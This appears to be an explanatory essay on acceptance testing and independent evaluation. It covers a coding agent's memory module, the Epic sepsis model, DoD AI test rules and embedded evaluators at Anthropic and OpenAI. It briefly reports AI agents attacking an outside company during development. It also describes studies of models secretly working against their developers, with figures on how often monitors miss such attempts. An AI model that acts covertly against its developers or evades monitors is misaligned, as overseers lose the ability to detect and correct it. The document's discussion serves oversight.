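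Yu's paper also lists the studies still needed and what each would hold fixed, what it would vary and what claim it could support. For example, Metis made the right permission decision in ten prepared cases, but the test never carried out the actions, so the next study would do that in an isolated environment. In another test, Yu removed two protections together and a forbidden action went through, so a further study would remove them one at a time.

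For the memory module, the two ideas fit into one table:

| Claim | Result | Next study |
|---|---|---|
| The module works as described | No failures in 200 trials | Repeat with inputs from the tasks it lost |
| The agent solves more of the developers' kind of task | Gain of 8.0 points, at least 3.4 | Compare with a placebo |
| The module causes no serious loss on unfamiliar repositories | Loss of 2.0 points, possibly as much as 7.7 | Run a larger external test |
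| The module saves maintainers time | Not tested | Run a trial with maintainers |

Even the word "accepted" can refer to very different evidence. Grynets and colleagues rank checks by what they could detect:

| Level | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The system's own report | Everything |
| L1 | Inspection of the output without running it | Missing references and wrong meaning |
| L2 | Installing or running the output | Wrong behaviour that causes no error |
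| L3 | Comparison with a reference answer | Whether a different answer is also valid |
| L4 | Comparison with the behaviour of the real source system | Differences on inputs that nobody tried |

A claim is only as strong as the weakest level at which evaluators checked any of its cases, so they should report how many cases they checked at each level. The levels do not record who wrote the cases, so even an L4 check is not necessarily an external test.

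In the database project, about 78% of PostgreSQL's "OK" verdicts proved nothing, because PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking that the things it refers to exist. The translation agent accepted 114 of its translations, but 25 of these were wrong or impossible to verify against Oracle. One repair lowered the number of accepted translations because two that had returned an empty value now raised an error, as Oracle does. The agent had become worse by the test of whether its code ran without errors, but the comparison with Oracle showed that it had improved.

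## Who tests before acceptance in medicine, defence and frontier AI

The memory module's developers can choose who writes the tests, who runs them and who makes the decision. Medical regulators, the US Department of Defense and the companies that build the most advanced AI models divide these jobs differently:

| Field | What the tests mainly cover | Who runs them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
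| Medical software | Correct calculation, and usefulness for the intended patients | Mostly the manufacturer, with more independence for riskier software | Regulators decide on sale, hospitals on use |
| US defence | Performance during development, then under realistic conditions | The programme and its contractors, then an independent test agency | The official who approves the purchase |
| Frontier AI | Capability, dangerous behaviour and safeguards | The company, and outsiders it invites | The company |

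### Three questions about medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators agree on common principles, published guidance in 2017 on the clinical evaluation of medical software. It divides the evidence into three parts, which the Digital Medicine Society defines briefly. For software that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, they would be:

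- **Valid clinical association:** the output is meaningful for the condition. A higher score must go with a higher risk of sepsis.
- **Analytical validation:** the software processes its input accurately and reliably. A given patient record must produce the correct score.
- **Clinical validation:** the software achieves its purpose in the target population. The warnings must work for real hospital patients.

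Analytical validation resembles a mechanism test, but evaluators can complete it without looking inside the software, by checking that every record produces the correct score. Clinical validation is closest to a capability test, although software can predict sepsis accurately without improving on what nurses would notice anyway. Only a comparison with ordinary care would show whether the software adds anything.

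Valid clinical association has no counterpart among mechanism, capability and external tests. It concerns the world more than the software, and evaluators can sometimes support it with earlier research before anyone writes code. For the memory module, the equivalent claim is that past repairs contain information that helps with later ones. If they don't, no memory module can help, however well it retrieves notes.

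The guidance also has no separate part for external tests. According to the Digital Medicine Society, the depth and independence of the evaluation depend on the software's risk. A manufacturer of low-risk software might therefore complete all three parts with little outside involvement.

IMDRF's documents are principles for regulators to adopt, not regulations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its own copy of this one. *SaMD Clinical Evaluation*, by the medical-device consultant Chen (2026), reports that the FDA withdrew that copy in January 2026. IMDRF's April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, places clinical evaluation within verification and validation. Later steps cover deployment, monitoring and performance in real use, so evaluation continues after acceptance.

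### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, developed and validated its sepsis prediction model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

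In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at their own university's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. A model's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than the figure Epic had reported.

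Chance can't explain a substantial gap, because with this many hospitalisations the standard error of the AUC is only about 0.006. Epic, the developer, also had a data set about ten times as large as Michigan's, so its figure didn't come from a small sample. But a large sample doesn't correct for a questionable definition of success or for patients who differ from those elsewhere.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes alone. The Michigan team considered this imprecise and not what matters to patients. The timing of onset also matters, because a warning is of little use once doctors have recognised the illness. The study does not show how much of the gap between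 the two results would remain if both had used the same definition.

The Epic sepsis model's performance also varies with the patients. A later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022 found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. With only nine hospitals, it is hard to tell which of these differences matters most, but the variation means that neither Michigan's 0.63 nor Epic's own figure can be assumed to hold at other hospitals.

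The data in both studies end in mid-2022, so they don't measure any version that Epic has released since. Epic's sepsis model is still a good example of a tool that many hospitals adopted before outsiders had published a test of it. The Michigan researchers complained that the growing use of proprietary models had left hospitals with confidential performance documents that nobody had peer-reviewed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

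### Developmental and operational testing

The US Department of Defense separates developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix faults while they build a system, from operational testing, in which an independent agency tests the system under realistic conditions. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, and a separate director oversees operational testing. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules for operational testing.

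Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds rules for AI. It distinguishes four sets of data:

| Data | Purpose | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check its learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Assess the trained model | Yes, shared with the testers |
| Independent test | Evaluate performance in operation | No |

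The independent set can't share any example with the other three. It has to represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and include both familiar and new kinds of cases. Under the manual, it should also grow over time, which partly offsets what the developers learn from earlier results.

Although the developers don't see the independent test data, the testers can see much of the developers' work. The programme manager has to give them the training data and the model's technical specifications. The testers also help shape the contract with the supplier so that it can grant them access to the trained model and training methods. The rule addresses a common problem, which is that outside testers may know too little about a system to test it well.

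Operational testers examine the model together with the rest of the system and its users. They consider, for example, whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. A system could pass mechanism, capability and external tests and still fail an operational test if its users misunderstand it.

The testers' independence has limits. They may use results from the contractor and from developmental testing as well as their own data. They report their findings, but an official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the programme proceeds.

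The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, so it doesn't cover a coding agent built on a language model. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The department intends to include both once the methods for testing them mature.

The Department of Defense has issued newer guidance on developmental testing, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and a guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025. The office responsible for this work acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively, and that the necessary methods and tools are still emerging.

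### Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models run most of their own tests and usually publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. They have also invited outsiders to look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Until recently, these outsiders often received only the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model, shortly before its release.

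Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model before release is too late and too narrow. A model can do harm inside the company before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't examine by questioning the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company while OpenAI was still developing the models behind them. A test of the final checkpoint couldn't have prevented the attack. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't affect its point about timing.

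In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and their training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

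In October, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access to its models, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of a model's architecture. METR may describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

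METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that outsiders in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. This rule can make even an honest review weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers give a favourable verdict on 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so the likelihood ratio of a favourable verdict is 3. If a company commissions three independent reviews and publishes only a favourable one, an unsafe model still has a 66% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.7³), and the ratio falls to about 1.5. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but a reader can't rule it out without knowing how many reviews took place.

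OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four assessors will examine:

| Assessor | Subject | Closest kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | External |
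| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Mechanism |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors that should catch it | External, plus a mechanism test of the monitors |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations of its models' behaviour | A test of the developer's tests |

None of the four assessors mainly measures whether a new model performs its tasks better than the old one, so OpenAI makes that comparison itself. The assessors also differ in independence. METR sets its own priorities, but it agreed with OpenAI in advance which training run to study. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work.

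Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The third question depends on the fourth. If monitors detect half of all attempts, three independent attempts would all go unnoticed 12.5% of the time. If they detect only a fifth, this rises to 51%. Apollo therefore has to establish how good the monitors are before it can treat a clean record as good evidence that nothing happened.

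### The dispute over employee-like access

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Other critics make the same point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed.

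Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and disclose when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Readers can tell roughly where evidence is missing, but not what it would have shown.

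OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This explains why a first programme might be limited, but the critics seem right on the narrower point that this access isn't equivalent to an employee's.

### Auditing procedures and testing systems

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed as SB 315, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover third-party evaluations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). With each new or substantially modified model, these developers must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part.

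From 1 January 2028, an independent third party must also audit each of these developers every year. A developer that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. The act calls for an "independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026), which also covers the internal controls that support compliance.

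An audit of procedures differs from an independent test of the system. An auditor of the memory module's developers would check whether they fixed their thresholds beforehand, kept the logs and ran the external test they had promised. An independent tester would run the module on unfamiliar repositories. The developers could pass the audit with a harmful module if their own rules were weak, or fail it with an excellent module because they had skipped a required review.

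Audits can still reveal things that a test can't. Someone who tests one version of the module doesn't know whether the developers tried 20 versions and submitted the best, but an auditor with access to the records could find out. The embedded evaluators Amodei describes would do both jobs, checking compliance and helping to assess the models.

Neither job includes the power to stop a release, which Amodei has called for separately. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he proposed in an earlier essay that qualified third parties test models for four kinds of risk and that a government agency be able to block models that fail. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation. These are proposals by the head of one company, and until a legislature adopts something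 similar, frontier developers still decide what passes.

### What independence costs

Some outside tests require very little access. The Michigan researchers could measure the sepsis model's performance by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients, even though the model was proprietary. Explaining the poor result would have required knowing more about how Epic built it. Mechanism tests need even more access, and developers have reasons to limit it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some of the company's safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then publish their reasoning and conclusions. Readers have to trust the evaluators about whatever they can't publish, which makes it more important that the evaluators don't depend on the company.

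Outsiders may also fail to get a system to perform as well as it can, much as the first laboratories that tried to reproduce Folkman's cancer result failed. Embedding them with the developers helps, but they may then adopt the developers' assumptions and stop noticing what the tests leave out. The defence manual's one-way sharing, from developers to testers, addresses half of this problem. A small team could go further by separating the outsiders who write its test cases from those who study the code and attack it.

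The number of evaluators also matters. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He sells security services, so he has a commercial interest, but his objection is reasonable. An evaluator who has read a tenth of the records can confidently report any problem found there but can't rule out problems in the rest.

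Independent testing also takes time. The Michigan study appeared 20 months after its last patient data, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI may be long enough for the company to replace some of the models under study. Evaluators can add this delay to the comparison of benefits and losses that they use for accepting a system. Let p be the chance that the system is harmful, d the chance that the test detects this, and L the loss from accepting a harmful system. The test costs C and delays acceptance by m months, and a good system brings a benefit b per month. If the test never rejects a good system, it is worth running before acceptance when

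p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × m × b

Suppose the memory module would save its users 10 hours a month, and an outside test takes two months and 40 hours of work. If there is a 20% chance that the module is harmful, the delay loses an expected 16 hours of savings, which brings the total to 56 hours. If the test would detect 80% of harmful modules, it is worth the delay when a harmful module would cause the loss of more than 350 hours. A module that damages a customer's payment code could easily exceed that figure, but one that wastes a few afternoons before someone switches it off would not.
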